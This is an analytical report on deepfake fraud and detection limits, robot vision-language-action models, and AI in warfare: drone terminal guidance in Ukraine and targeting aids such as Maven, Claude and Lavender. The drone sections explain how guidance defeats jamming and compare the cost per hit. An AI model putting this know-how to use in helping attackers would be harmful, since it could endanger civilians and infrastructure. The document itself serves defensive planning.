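The best-known loss to deepfake video predates all the current generators. In January 2024 an employee in the Hong Kong office of Arup, a British engineering firm, received a message supposedly from the company's finance chief about a secret transaction. He suspected fraud, but changed his mind after a video call in which he seemed to see the finance chief and several colleagues. He then made 15 transfers totalling HK$200 million, about US$25 million, and discovered the fraud only when he contacted head office. The Hong Kong police said the other people on the call were deepfakes, AI imitations of real people, which the criminals had probably made in advance from existing recordings.

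The employee made an extra check, as a sensible person might have done in 2020, and that check convinced him. The criminals only needed to show someone junior a few familiar faces giving orders on a small screen. They didn't need a minute of cinema-quality video, or even a live conversation.

The effect of fake war footage is harder to assess. Generated scenes of supposed strikes circulated during the 2026 Iran war, as they had during the twelve-day war between Israel and Iran in June 2025. In the earlier war, the BBC's verification team found that the three most viewed fakes had more than 100 million views between them. The fakes spread widely, but view counts don't measure how many people were persuaded, because one person can account for several views, and some people watch for only two seconds or because they have heard the clip is fake. To measure an effect on belief, researchers would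 have to compare similar people who did and did not see the clip, and ask them again some weeks later.

A fake video can do damage even if it doesn't change many minds for long. If a clip shows a hospital on fire, the emergency services have to check it, and patients' relatives may block the roads before anyone denies it.

### The case that cheap fakes were enough

Sceptics point out that propagandists never needed AI. In 2019 somebody slowed down a video of the American politician Nancy Pelosi so that she seemed drunk, and it drew millions of views. People have repeatedly passed off old footage, or scenes from the video game *Arma 3*, as current fighting. The deception comes mostly from the false caption, and viewers who want to believe it seldom examine the video closely.

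This argument is strong when applied to mass propaganda, where planners should expect AI to add only modestly to what the same people could already do without it. Generated video does remove one good defence, because a fact-checker can expose a recycled clip by finding the original, but a generated clip has no original. Generated video also lets a forger show an event for which no suitable old footage exists.

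The argument is much weaker for fraud, because a false caption cannot make a finance director appear to look at an employee and speak. AI helps an attacker most where people treat seeing someone as proof of identity, as they do in payment approvals, password resets and remote job interviews.

### Detectors and the base rate

Detectors that look for traces of AI generation work well on familiar material but badly on new material. Liang and colleagues tested seven conventional detectors and report the AUC, the chance that a detector gives a random fake a higher suspicion score than a random real clip (guessing gives 50%). The detectors had scored 67.6% to 98.6% on public reference data, but averaged between 43.9% and 57.3% on the crisis footage.

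General AI models did little better on the hardest clips. On 633 fakes that had fooled all five of their reviewers, Google's Gemini reached a balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on real and fake clips) of 54.7%. When Liang and colleagues simulated the spread of clips through social media, the share of fakes caught by models trained for the task fell from 46.0% to 1.4%. A detector's score on clean files is therefore a poor guide to how well it will do on a video that has been shared several times.

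Even an excellent detector has trouble when fakes are rare. Suppose it raises an alarm for 95% of fakes (its sensitivity) and correctly passes 95% of real videos (its specificity), and 1 video in 1,000 is fake. Out of a million videos:

| | Fake | Real |
|---|---|---|
| Alarm | 950 | 49,950 |
| No alarm | 50 | 949,050 |

Only 950 of the 50,900 alarms, about 2%, are correct. To make half the alarms correct, the detector would have to cut its false alarms from 5% of real videos to about 0.1%. A platform that deleted everything the detector flagged would delete about 53 real videos for each fake.

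The same detector is much more useful on a small set of suspicious clips. If an analyst submits only clips from anonymous new accounts, and one in five of those is fake, about 83% of the alarms will be correct. Detectors are therefore useful for deciding which clips a person should examine first, provided someone has tested them on clips from recent generators and on reshared files.

### Watermarks, signatures and call-backs

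A watermark is a hidden pattern that the generator puts into its output. Google adds one called SynthID to Veo 3's videos, and finding it is good evidence that a clip is AI-generated. A clip without SynthID may still have been generated by another company's model, or by an open-weight model whose user removed the watermarking step.

Signed provenance records where a file came from and how it has changed. Under the C2PA standard, which camera makers, software companies and news organisations support, a camera or editing program attaches this record with a cryptographic signature, so that later tampering with the file or the record can be detected. The signature identifies the source but can't prove that the scene matches its caption, and someone can use a signing camera to film a fake video on a screen. Many websites also strip the record when a user uploads a file, so a missing record doesn't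 indicate forgery. An organisation benefits most by signing its own announcements and telling journalists where to check them.

For payments, the best defence is to verify requests by phone, which doesn't require anyone to judge a video. An employee who receives an unusual request ends the call and phones the person on a number already in the company's records, never one from the message. A second employee makes a separate call before approving any large transfer or change of bank details. The rule has to cover requests from the chief executive too, because the forger will probably impersonate someone whom staff are afraid to question. A call-back could have stopped the Arup transfers in 2024, and it will work just as well against next year's video models, as long as the attacker doesn't also control the phone line.

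## Robots that follow instructions, in the laboratory and in war

To follow an instruction, a robot has to match the words to what its cameras show, then move accordingly. Until about 2022, engineers mostly wrote a separate program or trained a separate model for each job. Developers have since built general models that let robots tidy an unfamiliar kitchen or fold a shirt, although small changes in the scene can still make them fail. Robots have spread much faster in war, where armies accept failure rates that households would not. The drones and ground vehicles in Ukraine rely mainly on human operators and older, narrower software.

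### How a sentence becomes a movement

A vision-language-action model (VLA) takes camera images and a verbal instruction and outputs robot movements. Its developers usually start with a vision-language model, which has learned from web pages what things look like and what people call them. They then train it on recordings of robots at work. In most of these, a person steers the robot by remote control, so each recording pairs camera images with the movements of the robot's arm that followed.

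In use, the model repeatedly receives the latest images and the instruction, predicts the next movement and sends it to the motors.

*RT-2* (Brohan, Brown and colleagues, 2023) introduced the term vision-language-action (VLA) model for a Google DeepMind model that outputs movements as if they were words. Each movement consists of eight whole numbers. The first determines whether the robot stops, the next three set how far the gripper moves in each direction, three more set how it rotates, and the last sets how far it opens. Apart from the stop signal, each number represents one of 256 equal intervals, or bins.

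In one training example, the instruction is "I'm hungry", the plan is to pick up a chocolate bar, and the movement is written as 1 128 124 136 121 158 111 255. If the gripper could move up to 10 centimetres either way in one command, dividing that range into 256 bins would make each bin about 0.8 millimetres wide. Bin 128 would then mean almost no movement, and bin 136 would mean about 7 millimetres.

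This method lets developers reuse a language model without adding any parts, but it is slow. The largest RT-2 model had 55 billion parameters, ran in a data centre and produced one to three commands a second. At two commands a second, an arm moving at half a metre a second travels 25 centimetres between corrections.

Black, Brown and colleagues (2024), in *π0*, describe a faster method from the American company Physical Intelligence. Their model generates 50 movements at once, which at 50 movements a second is one second of motion. It uses flow matching, a relative of the diffusion method behind most video generators. Training mixes a recorded sequence of movements A with random noise ε:

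A_τ = τA + (1 − τ)ε

Here τ runs from 0 (pure noise) to 1 (the recording). The direction from the noise to the recording is A − ε, and a small network called the action expert learns to predict it from the images, the instruction and the robot's joint positions. To act, the model starts with fresh noise and takes ten steps, each adding a tenth of the predicted direction. If one number in the noise is −1 and the right movement is 0.5, the direction is 1.5, so each step adds 0.15 and the tenth step reaches 0.5.

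Starting from noise helps when there are several good ways to do something. If half the people in the recordings reached round a cup on the left and half on the right, a model that averaged the two routes would hit the cup. π0 can take either route, depending on the noise it starts from. Generating a whole sequence takes 73 milliseconds on a desktop graphics card, according to *Vision-Language-Action Models*, a survey of 89 works (Kadam and Parsa, 2026). But the robot doesn't react to new images while it carries out a sequence, so developers often have it carry out only the first part before the model predicts again.

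### What RT-2 learned from the web

Brohan and colleagues compared RT-2 with its predecessor, RT-1, which was not trained on web images and text. Both learned from the same recordings, which 13 robots produced over 17 months in an office kitchen. The test covered more than 200 familiar tasks and more than 280 with new objects, backgrounds or surroundings.

| Test | RT-1 | RT-2, largest version |
|---|---|---|
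| Familiar tasks | 92% | 91% |
| New objects, easy | 31% | 70% |
| New objects, hard | 43% | 62% |
| New backgrounds, easy | 71% | 96% |
| New backgrounds, hard | 9% | 48% |
| New surroundings, easy | 26% | 63% |
| New surroundings, hard | 14% | 35% |
| Average of the six unseen categories | 32% | 62% |

Knowledge from the web probably explains much of the difference. A version of RT-2 with 5 billion parameters averaged 44% on the unseen tasks, but only 9% when the researchers trained it from scratch on robot data. RT-2 could also place an apple next to a picture of a tree, or move a can to the person wearing glasses, although the robot recordings contained no such requests.

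The web training gave RT-2 no new physical skills. It did badly at grasping things by the handle, wiping with a towel and folding. When it had to push a pen across a table, it went to the right object, but the pen rolled off the edge. The 62% therefore mostly measures how often a robot that could already pick things up and put them down did so with the right object. Planners can't use it as the success rate for an arbitrary physical job.

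### Unfamiliar homes and new robot bodies

Physical Intelligence's *π0.5* (2025) tested whether a robot could clean in homes that were not in its training data. A two-armed robot on wheels put dishes in the sink, items in a drawer and clothes in a laundry basket in three real homes, with ten trials for each task. The tasks took about two to five minutes. The model received a general command, such as "place the dishes in the sink", and worked out the steps itself. The company reports consistent success, but it scored trials by roughly the share of steps completed, so a robot that put half the dishes in the sink would score about 50%.

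In a second experiment, the researchers trained versions of the model on recordings from 3, 12, 22, 53, 82 and 104 locations, using the same amount of data for each. Performance in unfamiliar mock homes generally rose with the number of locations, so variety mattered as well as quantity. With 104 locations, the model did about as well as one trained in the test homes themselves. Data from other kinds of robot and other sources also helped, and the model did much worse without it.

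A year later, *π0.7* (Ai, Amin and colleagues, 2026) added more detail to the instructions. During training, the model sees labels for each recorded attempt's speed, its quality on a scale of 1 to 5, and where the robot made a mistake. The model can then learn from failures without copying them, because the user asks for a fast attempt of quality 5 with no mistakes. A second model generates pictures of how the scene should look a moment later. These show details that are hard to put into words, such as where to hold a fridge door.

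The company reports that π0.7 folded a T-shirt with a robot that had never trained on folding laundry, though the model had learned the skill from recordings of other robots. It did about as well as expert human operators did on their first attempts at steering that robot. It also loaded a sweet potato into an air fryer, a new task, while a person coached it one step at a time. The researchers could then train the model on the coaching so that the robot did the job alone. This is impressive progress over RT-2, which could not fold a towel even with the robot it had trained on, but the evidence comes from the company that makes π0.7.

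Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics divides the work between a large model in a data centre and a smaller program on the robot. Kadam and Parsa put the system's total delay at about a quarter of a second. The successor, Gemini Robotics 1.5, writes out its reasoning between movements. It also transfers skills among a small two-armed robot, a pair of industrial arms and a humanoid, using a method that Google has named but not explained.

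Nvidia's GR00T models matter more to threat planners because anyone can download them. Nvidia trained the first version, N1, on data from real humanoids, human video, 780,000 simulated attempts and about 300,000 attempts generated by a video model. Nvidia says the next version, N1.5, followed instructions on a humanoid 93.3% of the time, up from 46.6% for N1. N1.7 added 20,000 hours of first-person human video to the training data. Kadam and Parsa point out that Nvidia describes the later versions only in release notes, so outsiders cannot properly check the data or the tests.

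### Predicting what the robot will see

Some newer models, called world-action models, learn to predict future images as well as movements. Most start from a video generator, and researchers hope that a model that has learned how objects fall, slide and fold will need fewer robot recordings. DreamZero, which has 14 billion parameters, trained on about 500 hours of varied robot data. Kadam and Parsa report its developers' claim that it made more than twice as much progress on unfamiliar tasks as leading VLAs. It can correct its movements about seven times a second.

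*HWAM* (Yang, Rong and colleagues, 2026) applied the idea to a humanoid from the Chinese company LimX Dynamics. A humanoid's arm may not go where the model sends it, because a separate program is also moving the legs and trunk to keep the robot upright. The researchers therefore trained the model to predict both the command and the position the body would actually reach. It succeeded 70.6% of the time in a candy-picking task, compared with 43.3% for a rival model that also learned from video. Most of the researchers work for LimX, and the robot is still far from dependable, since it failed about three times in ten.

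Another approach is to show the robot a task instead of describing it. Benaich reports that Skild's S1 model, trained on 100,000 hours of data, scored 66% on unfamiliar tasks when it watched a video of somebody doing them. A version given only a verbal instruction scored 9% with the same data and computing power. Skild devised the measure, which adds up success over the steps of a task, but the large gap still suggests that words often describe movements poorly.

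### High scores and small changes

The most common test for VLAs is LIBERO, a set of simulated tasks for a robot arm. Several models now score about 97% or 98%. SimVLA reaches 98.6% with only half a billion parameters and no earlier training on robots, so LIBERO can no longer measure what that training adds.

Models score much lower on two modified versions of the test. In LIBERO-PRO, researchers move objects or ask for a different object in the same scene. OpenVLA and π0, which both score above 90% on the ordinary test, score 0% on this one. In LIBERO-Plus, which varies several conditions, changing either the camera angle or the arm's starting position can cut success from about 95% to under 30%.

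*APT* (Xu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) attributes the collapse to the training data. A 20-second recording at 50 images a second contains 1,000 images but only one sentence of instruction. If a scene nearly always appears with the same task, the model can predict the right movement from the images alone. It then reaches for the usual bottle even when asked for the bowl.

In tests by Xu and colleagues, π0.5 succeeded 17% to 38% of the time on three of the four sets of tasks when objects had swapped places, and 8% on the fourth. When the instruction named a different object, it succeeded at most 1% of the time. Its average across both kinds of test was 11%. Xu and colleagues' method first trains the action expert on images and movements without words, then adds language. The best version averaged 27%.

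These figures probably understate what a good VLA can do, since the models had received extra training on LIBERO's narrow set of scenes. On another simulated test, with varied layouts and instructions, π0.5 succeeded 84% of the time with familiar objects and 50% with new objects in new surroundings. Planners should ask what changed between training and testing, because a robot that does a job perfectly in a video may be able to do it only with the room arranged that way.

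Real equipment adds further problems. In *Vision-Language-Action Models*, Hochedel and Lalonde (2026) describe trying to run OpenVLA on the UR5e, a common industrial arm. The model's predictions looked promising compared with recordings, but the arm moved unstably. They traced much of the trouble to practical details, such as which point the model measured positions from, whether images and movements were correctly matched in time, and whether the software had resized images the same way as in training. Someone who downloads an open-weight robot model therefore still needs an engineer, good recordings and time.

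### Twenty steps at 95%

Even a small chance of failure at each step can make a robot likely to fail at a long job. Suppose a robot has to complete 20 steps to clear a table, each step succeeds 95% of the time, failures are independent, and any failure ruins the job. The robot will clear the table about 36% of the time (0.95²⁰). To clear it 90% of the time, it would need to succeed at about 99.5% of steps.

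A robot that can notice a failed step and safely retry it once does far better. Each step then succeeds 1 − 0.05² = 99.75% of the time, and the whole job 95% of the time. But some failures, such as dropping a glass, can't be undone. If half the failures are like that, a retry raises the success rate per step only to 97.4%, and the robot finishes the job 59% of the time.

The scoring method can hide this. If the robot could carry on after each failure, it would complete 95% of the steps on average and score 95% under a rule like the one in the π0.5 tests, but it would clear the whole table only about one time in three.

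### Why software has improved faster

Robotics has no accepted equivalent of METR's time horizon. Kadam and Parsa found that laboratories run their own real-world tests, which are rarely comparable, so nobody can calculate a sound doubling time. As a rough comparison, RT-2's tests in 2023 mostly involved picking up or moving one object, and in 2025 π0.5 was doing household jobs that took a few minutes. Over about the same period, the 50% time horizon for software tasks rose from 4 minutes with GPT-4 to 3 hours with GPT-5.

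Robot developers have to produce most of their training data, whereas language model developers could start with text and code that people had already written. A robot that records for eight hours a day, 250 days a year, yields 2,000 hours, so one robot would need five years to record π0's roughly 10,000 hours and fifty years to record Skild's 100,000. Human video and simulation reduce the amount of robot recording needed, but neither captures exactly what a particular robot's motors did and what its gripper sensed.

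Practice also takes more time and work for a robot than for a software agent. A developer can run a thousand copies of a software agent overnight and reset each one in seconds, but after a robot puts dishes away, somebody has to take them out again before the next attempt. Some laboratories now have robots reset their own test scenes and work day and night, though each attempt still takes time and wears out parts. Physical Intelligence also trained an earlier model on the model's own attempts at making espresso, folding laundry and assembling boxes. On the hardest of these tasks, this training more than doubled the work done per hour and roughly halved the failure rate.

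Self-driving cars show how much longer it can take to make a robot safe than to make it work. A car is simpler to control than a pair of robotic hands, but a single mistake can kill somebody. In 2005 five driverless vehicles finished DARPA's 132-mile desert race. Waymo, Google's sister company, opened a fully driverless taxi service to the public only in October 2020, in part of the Phoenix area.

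Kalra and Paddock calculated for RAND in 2016 how much driving it would take to prove that a driverless car was safe. American drivers were causing 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. If driverless cars had the same death rate, the chance of no deaths in m miles would be e^(−1.09m/100,000,000). That chance falls to 5% at about 275 million miles, so the cars would have to drive that far without a death to show with 95% confidence that they were no worse than American drivers. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take twelve and a half years to cover that distance.

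Once Waymo's system was good enough, it spread quickly. Paid trips rose from about 100,000 a week in August 2024 to more than 250,000 a week in April 2025. A planner who watches only how many robots are in use could therefore see little change for years and then a sudden rise. Progress in tests on unfamiliar scenes gives an earlier warning.

Benaich thinks robotics is approaching its "GPT-2 moment", a reference to OpenAI's 2019 model, which wrote fluent text but had little practical use. GPT-4 followed four years later. Benaich invests in robotics companies, and robot data may not accumulate as text did, so a similar four-year advance in robotics is at best one scenario among several.

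### Terminal guidance in Ukraine

Armies can use robots that have not been proven safe. A drone that costs a few hundred dollars and is meant to explode can be useful even if it usually misses. Its task is also short, so failures have less chance to accumulate than in a household task with 20 steps.

The most common type of drone in Ukraine is the first-person-view (FPV) drone, which a pilot steers by watching its camera feed through goggles. Jammers can drown out the radio link between pilot and drone with noise. The link also tends to fail near the ground, where trees, hills and buildings block the signal, so the pilot may lose the picture just before impact.

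Terminal guidance covers this last stretch. The pilot flies to the area, finds a target on the screen and marks it. A small computer on the drone stores what the marked patch looks like, searches for it in each new image and steers towards it. If the link fails, the drone continues towards the target without the pilot. At 25 metres a second, a drone that loses contact 250 metres from the target has to steer itself for ten seconds.

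The software for this doesn't need to process language and may not need to identify the object. A simple tracker follows a pattern of light and dark, but may lose the target behind smoke or switch to a similar shape nearby. Better systems add a detector, a network trained on labelled pictures of vehicles or people, which can find the target again. In both cases, a person still chooses the target but can't correct the choice once the link is lost.

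### What the published hit rates show

In March 2025, Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, an American think tank, reported that autonomous navigation raised the share of drones that hit their targets from 10–20% to around 70–80%. If each drone has an independent 15% chance of a hit, an army needs 15 drones for at least a 90% chance of at least one hit, compared with two drones if each has a 75% chance.

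Other sources give a higher starting hit rate. In February 2025 Jack Watling and Nick Reynolds of the Royal United Services Institute, a British defence think tank, wrote that 60–80% of Ukrainian FPV drones failed to reach their targets, so 20–40% did reach them. With a 30% chance per drone, an army needs seven drones rather than 15. Terminal guidance still helps, but by much less than Bondar's range suggests.

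Jakub Jajcay, who served with a drone team in Ukraine, published his own count of the team's results in *War on the Rocks* in 2025. The team hit the intended target in 43% of the sorties it flew. The rate fell to between 20% and 30% when he included missions the team had to decline because of weather, jamming or technical faults. Both figures are correct, but a company could make its product look twice as good by comparing one with the other.

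Bondar's figures don't come from a controlled trial with published counts, and they may overstate how much guidance helps. The teams that receive new guidance equipment may be the best ones, or may save it for easy targets, and developers have a product to sell. Watling and Reynolds also noted that most drones that struck armoured vehicles failed to destroy them, so hits can't be counted as destroyed vehicles. A better test would randomly give the same crews drones with or without guidance and count every launch. Until someone publishes such a test, a planner could reasonably assume that terminal guidance doubles the hit rate where jamming is heavy, and check whether the defence would also survive a fivefold rise.

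### Drones that find their own targets

Weapons that select their own targets are older than modern AI. Israel's Harpy, which dates from the 1990s, searches for radar signals and dives at their source. In 2021 a United Nations panel reported that forces in Libya had used weapons including the Turkish Kargu-2, which could attack without a data link to an operator. The panel did not establish that any of these weapons had chosen and killed a person by itself.

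In June 2025 Ukrainian military intelligence said that a Russian drone, the V2U, could search for and select targets on its own using a small commercial Nvidia computer. Ukraine had recovered examples, so the description of the hardware is fairly credible. Wreckage provides less evidence of how often the drone picked the right target.

Drones in a swarm coordinate with one another, so one person can direct several. The *Wall Street Journal* reported in September 2025 that Ukrainian units had used software from the company Swarmer in more than 100 operations. A typical group had only three drones, one to observe and two to drop bombs. Units had used up to eight at a time, and the company had tested the software with 25. People still approved the attacks. The immediate benefit is that units need fewer trained pilots, who are scarce.

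### Ground vehicles and humanoids

Uncrewed ground vehicles carry ammunition forward, bring wounded soldiers back, lay mines and sometimes carry a machine gun. In December 2024, a Ukrainian brigade attacked Russian positions near Lyptsi, in the Kharkiv region, with dozens of ground and air robots and no infantry. In July 2025, another brigade said Russian soldiers had surrendered to its drones and ground robots. President Zelensky said in April 2026 that ground robots had carried out more than 22,000 missions in three months, about 240 a day.

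The number of missions is weak evidence of progress in AI, because people steer most of these vehicles by remote control, often over a satellite link. They do so because driving automatically across mud, craters and wire is harder than flying automatically through open air. The figures do show that a robot without much autonomy can become militarily important if it spares a driver from a road under fire. However, the figures come from one side in the war, which has reason to publicise its successes.

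Militaries have barely begun to try humanoid robots. *Time* reported in March 2026 that the American company Foundation had sent two of its Phantom robots to Ukraine for trials. Two robots are enough to test what breaks in the cold and mud, but too few to change a battle. A wheeled or tracked vehicle is cheaper, carries more and doesn't fall over. A humanoid makes more sense where it has to use stairs, doors and tools made for people, but even laboratory models are still unreliable at those tasks.

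### Why language-conditioned models are mostly absent

None of these combat systems is publicly known to use a vision-language-action model. The drones use trackers, detectors and ordinary flight control, and people steer the ground vehicles. A military could be keeping an exception secret, but there are good technical reasons not to use these models in such systems.

One limit is computing power. Kadam and Parsa found that every vision-language-action model (VLA) whose developers named the hardware ran on a desktop or data-centre chip. Small robot computers appeared only in a secondary role, in systems that split the work between computers. OpenVLA needs 15 gigabytes of memory and produces about six commands a second on a graphics card that can draw 450 watts, far too much for a small drone that also needs power to fly.

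Developers can instead run the large model on a remote computer. Kadam and Parsa describe one such navigation system, which tolerates delays of up to six seconds. It reached its goal among pedestrians without a collision in 85% of trials. But jamming can cut the link for much longer, so this design fails in the conditions that terminal guidance is meant to handle.

Language is also of little use for controlling a single attack drone, because marking a target on a screen is quicker and more precise than describing it. It is more useful for directing a group. In February 2026 Bloomberg reported on a $100 million Pentagon contest for software that turns a commander's spoken orders into instructions for many drones. The software is still in development, and its language model could translate the orders while older software flies the aircraft.

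Model size may not remain an obstacle. SmolVLA has 0.45 billion parameters, less than a hundredth as many as the largest RT-2, and its developers designed it to run on consumer chips or even an ordinary processor. A planner should watch for a model of that size that runs entirely on a moving robot and passes tests with changed scenes. If it also has open weights, hostile actors could start adapting it the day it is released.

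### Countermeasures and production

Terminal guidance weakens jamming, an important defence. A jammer that cuts the control link in the last few hundred metres no longer stops the drone, though it still helps if it breaks the link before the pilot has marked a target. Smoke, camouflage and decoys become more useful because they interfere with what the camera sees. Nets over roads, armour cages, shotguns and interceptor drones work whether a person or a computer is steering.

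Drones can also avoid jamming without AI. Since 2024 both armies have used large numbers of drones that trail a thin optical fibre, which carries the video and the pilot's commands. Jammers can't affect this signal, and the pilot keeps control until impact. The fibre adds weight, can snag and limits the drone's range. A defender who prepared only for AI guidance would have missed this simpler method.

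The supply of guidance equipment also limits its effect. In July 2025 the company Auterion announced it would deliver 33,000 guidance kits to Ukraine by the end of the year under a Pentagon contract worth about $50 million. Ukraine planned to buy about 4.5 million FPV drones in 2025, so the kits would have equipped fewer than 1% of them. Other companies make guidance modules, but they compete for cameras, chips, motors and batteries, many of which come from China.

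The contract works out at about $1,500 per kit, which may include software and support. The table gives the average cost of a hit, assuming the drone itself costs $500.

| Drone | Chance of a hit | Cost per hit |
|---|---|---|
| Without guidance, low estimate | 15% | $3,333 |
| Without guidance, higher estimate | 30% | $1,667 |
| With a $1,500 kit | 75% | $2,667 |

The kit saves money only if unguided drones perform as badly as Bondar's figures suggest, though a cheaper module could save money even if they performed somewhat better. An army might buy the kit anyway to save pilots' time or to hit a target that will soon move. Once the software works, copying it costs almost nothing, so the price of the hardware will probably fall faster than the price of the drone.

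A terrorist or criminal group needs only a few drones, not the millions an army needs, so production hardly limits it. Explosives and a place to practise may be harder to get. A power company that relies on jamming to protect a substation should assume that such a group could eventually get round it with a tracker or a reel of fibre. A strong mesh screen around the transformers would take longer to build, but it works against drones that use either method and against ordinary radio-controlled drones.

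## Advice to commanders in war

Most military AI advises people instead of steering weapons. Decision-support systems gather information and recommend actions to a person who decides. In 2026 the American military used one with a built-in commercial language model to help plan strikes on Iran. Such systems let a small staff prepare many more strikes. There is much less public evidence that they make strikes more accurate, and some of the most quoted figures about their speed measure less than they seem to.

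### From sensor data to a ranked list

Soldiers call the steps that lead to a strike the kill chain. Anthropic's *Measuring tactical intelligence targeting and conventional weapons capabilities of AI models* (2026) gives a common version: find, fix, track, target, engage, assess. To find a target is to identify a person, vehicle or building and work out why it matters. To fix it is to establish where it is at a particular time. A decision-support system can help at every step except the firing, and the work usually runs in this order:

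1. The system collects satellite images, drone video, radar tracks, intercepted messages and written reports.
2. A vision program trained on labelled pictures marks objects that look like launchers, vehicles or people, and gives each a confidence score.
3. Other software puts these marks on a map and links those that seem to belong together, such as a parked lorry and a military radio signal from the same yard.
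4. The system ranks the possible targets and may suggest a weapon for each.
5. Officers, often with a lawyer, approve or reject the suggestions.
6. After the strike, analysts use new images to judge whether it worked.

The Pentagon has not published how its system ranks targets, so this example is invented. A target's score is its importance out of 10, times the probability that the system has identified it correctly, times the probability that the weapon destroys it. A mobile launcher scores 9 × 0.6 × 0.8 = 4.3. A command post scores 6 × 0.95 × 0.9 = 5.1, so it ranks first. But the 95% comes from a record several years old, and the army may have moved out since. If 50% is a fairer estimate, the command post scores 2.7 and belongs below the launcher. An officer who sees only the ranking cannot tell that it depends on an old record.

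Long before the final approval, people also decide how confident the software must be before it suggests a target, and how much civilian harm is acceptable for each kind of target. These settings apply to hundreds of targets at once, so a bad setting can do more damage than a bad approval.

Georgia Tech's *US Military Leans Into AI for Attack on Iran* (2026) distinguishes decision support from automated weapons, which have some ability to select or attack targets by themselves. In practice, the distinction depends on how carefully an officer checks the software's suggestions, because an officer who approves all of them leaves the choice to the software.

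### Project Maven, from drone video to Claude

Project Maven began in 2017 because the Pentagon had more drone video than its analysts could watch. Google worked on it at first but left in 2018 after protests, and the software company Palantir stepped in. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), an investigation for the monitoring group Airwars, draws on a recent book by the journalist Katrina Manson to date Maven's first use in war. Its vision software reached Iraq, Syria and Somalia in December 2017, years earlier than outsiders had known.

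An early case shows the limits of such software. In October 2019, American special forces raided the compound of the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi in Syria. Maven detected a vehicle nearby that human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack. The attack killed two men and tore off the right arm of a third, who later told the broadcaster NPR that they were farm labourers on their way home. The military rejected his claim and never released the results of a second review. Maven had correctly detected a vehicle, but somebody still had to judge within minutes who was in it and whether they were a threat.

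Palantir's $1.3 billion Maven Smart System puts battlefield data, intelligence reports and surveillance footage on one map and uses AI to detect targets, according to GZERO Media's *How AI is being used in the Iran war*. More than 20,000 military personnel were using it by May 2025.

Anthropic's language model Claude came later. In November 2024 Anthropic, Palantir and Amazon announced that they would offer it to American intelligence and defence agencies through Palantir's software. Maven's own algorithms pick out possible targets in satellite and other data, according to Georgia Tech, while Claude helps planners sort the information and set priorities.

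In January 2026, special forces used Claude during the raid that captured the Venezuelan president, Nicolás Maduro, according to a *Wall Street Journal* report cited by Scientific American. The US military used it on a much larger scale on 28 February, when the United States and Israel attacked Iran. According to reporting by the *Washington Post* and the *Guardian*, summarised in The Decoder's *US military uses Anthropic's Claude for AI-driven strike planning in Iran war*, the system suggested hundreds of targets, gave their coordinates and ranked them by importance. It also recommended weapons, taking account of stocks and each weapon's past performance against similar targets, and assessed the legal grounds for a strike.

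The public evidence for this is second-hand. Two sources told CBS News that the military had used Claude in the attack and was still using it, but the Pentagon has not said exactly how. A planner can be fairly confident that the model was involved, but much less confident about how much it contributed to any particular strike.

### Gospel, Lavender and the habit of agreeing

Israel used two decision-support systems in Gaza after October 2023. Gospel recommends buildings to strike, and Lavender scores people on how likely they are to be militants. Most of what outsiders know about how soldiers used Lavender comes from *+972 Magazine*, which interviewed six Israeli intelligence officers for an April 2024 report. They said Lavender had marked up to 37,000 people, that the army knew the system was wrong about 10% of the time, and that officers often spent about 20 seconds on a name, mainly to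 check that the target was a man.

If these figures are right, about 3,700 of the people on the list did not belong there. One person would need about 206 hours, or 26 working days, to check all 37,000 names at 20 seconds each. The Israeli military denied using AI to identify terrorists. It said the system was a database for cross-referencing intelligence, and that analysts had to examine each target independently.

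Outsiders can't settle the dispute because the officers are anonymous and the records are secret. Still, in both accounts a person approves each target, and the accounts differ on how much that person checks. So planners learn little from being told that a human makes the final decision, unless they also know how long that person has to decide and what evidence that person sees.

Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's answer too readily, is much older than language models. In March 2003 an American Patriot battery classified a British Tornado jet as an incoming missile, and the battery's crew fired, killing both airmen. In 2024 Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn published an experiment in which 9,000 adults in nine countries tried to identify aircraft with and without an AI's advice. People with very little experience of AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. Those with a little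 more tended to trust it too much, and the effect levelled off among the most knowledgeable. A short introductory course may therefore make staff more confident in a system without making them better at catching its mistakes.

Suppose a system suggests 1,000 targets and 50 are wrong. A reviewer who catches 80% of the errors lets 10 through, but a hurried one who catches 20% lets 40 through. A second reviewer who also catches 80%, independently of the first, would reduce the 10 to 2. But if both look at the same old photograph, they will probably miss the same errors, so the second reviewer should start from different evidence.

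An army can measure the bias by planting false targets in the list during an exercise and counting how many its officers reject. Repeating the exercise at several speeds would also show what pace is too fast. Witnesses told Congress in September that human approval may not be enough to keep control as AI shortens the time to intervene (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). That is plausible, but without such tests nobody can say at what speed approval stops being enough.

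### A thousand targets in a day

American forces struck about 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the Iran war. Newspapers and academics have often attributed this to AI, but how much AI contributed is not public. Militaries prepare target lists for possible wars long in advance, so some of the 1,000 were very likely ready before anyone used Maven that day. The pace also depended on having enough aircraft and missiles in range.

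A total of 1,000 strikes in a day is compatible with either careful or superficial human review of the targets. Suppose, for illustration, that 20 reviewers were on duty at all times. They would have had 28,800 minutes in the day, or about 29 minutes per target. If staff had already checked half the targets before the war, the reviewers would have had nearly an hour for each of the others. If there were only 20 reviewers in total, each working an eight-hour shift, they would have had less than 10 minutes per target.

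The Decoder reports the other famous figure as an artillery unit doing the work of 2,000 staff with 20 people. The figure comes from Emelia Probasco's 2024 study for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, which looked at how the Army's 18th Airborne Corps had used Maven in exercises. The study compared a targeting cell of about 20 people with the more than 2,000 who had worked on targeting in the 2003 invasion of Iraq.

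The study compared staff numbers two decades apart. Sensors, networks and weapons improved in between, and an exercise has no real enemy trying to hide. The study didn't compare how many of the targets were correct. It was also published before Anthropic and Palantir announced their partnership, so the saving in staff can't be due to Claude. Maven probably saves a great deal of labour, but a planner shouldn't assume that buying similar software gives an adversary the equivalent of a hundred times its staff.

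An adversary's supply of weapons may limit its attacks even if AI speeds up its targeting. Suppose it can prepare 30 targets and fire 40 missiles a day. If AI raises the number of targets to 300, it can still fire only 40 missiles. It can make up to 10 more strikes a day and choose the best 40 of the 300 targets. A country with few missiles gains mainly from choosing better targets. A defender should therefore focus more on protecting what matters most than on preparing for ten times as many attacks.

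Scott Bade, an analyst at the consultancy Eurasia Group, told GZERO Media that the Pentagon uses AI largely for predicting repairs, moving supplies and similar office tasks. In a long war, these tasks can matter as much as targeting, because aircraft can't strike targets while they wait for parts.

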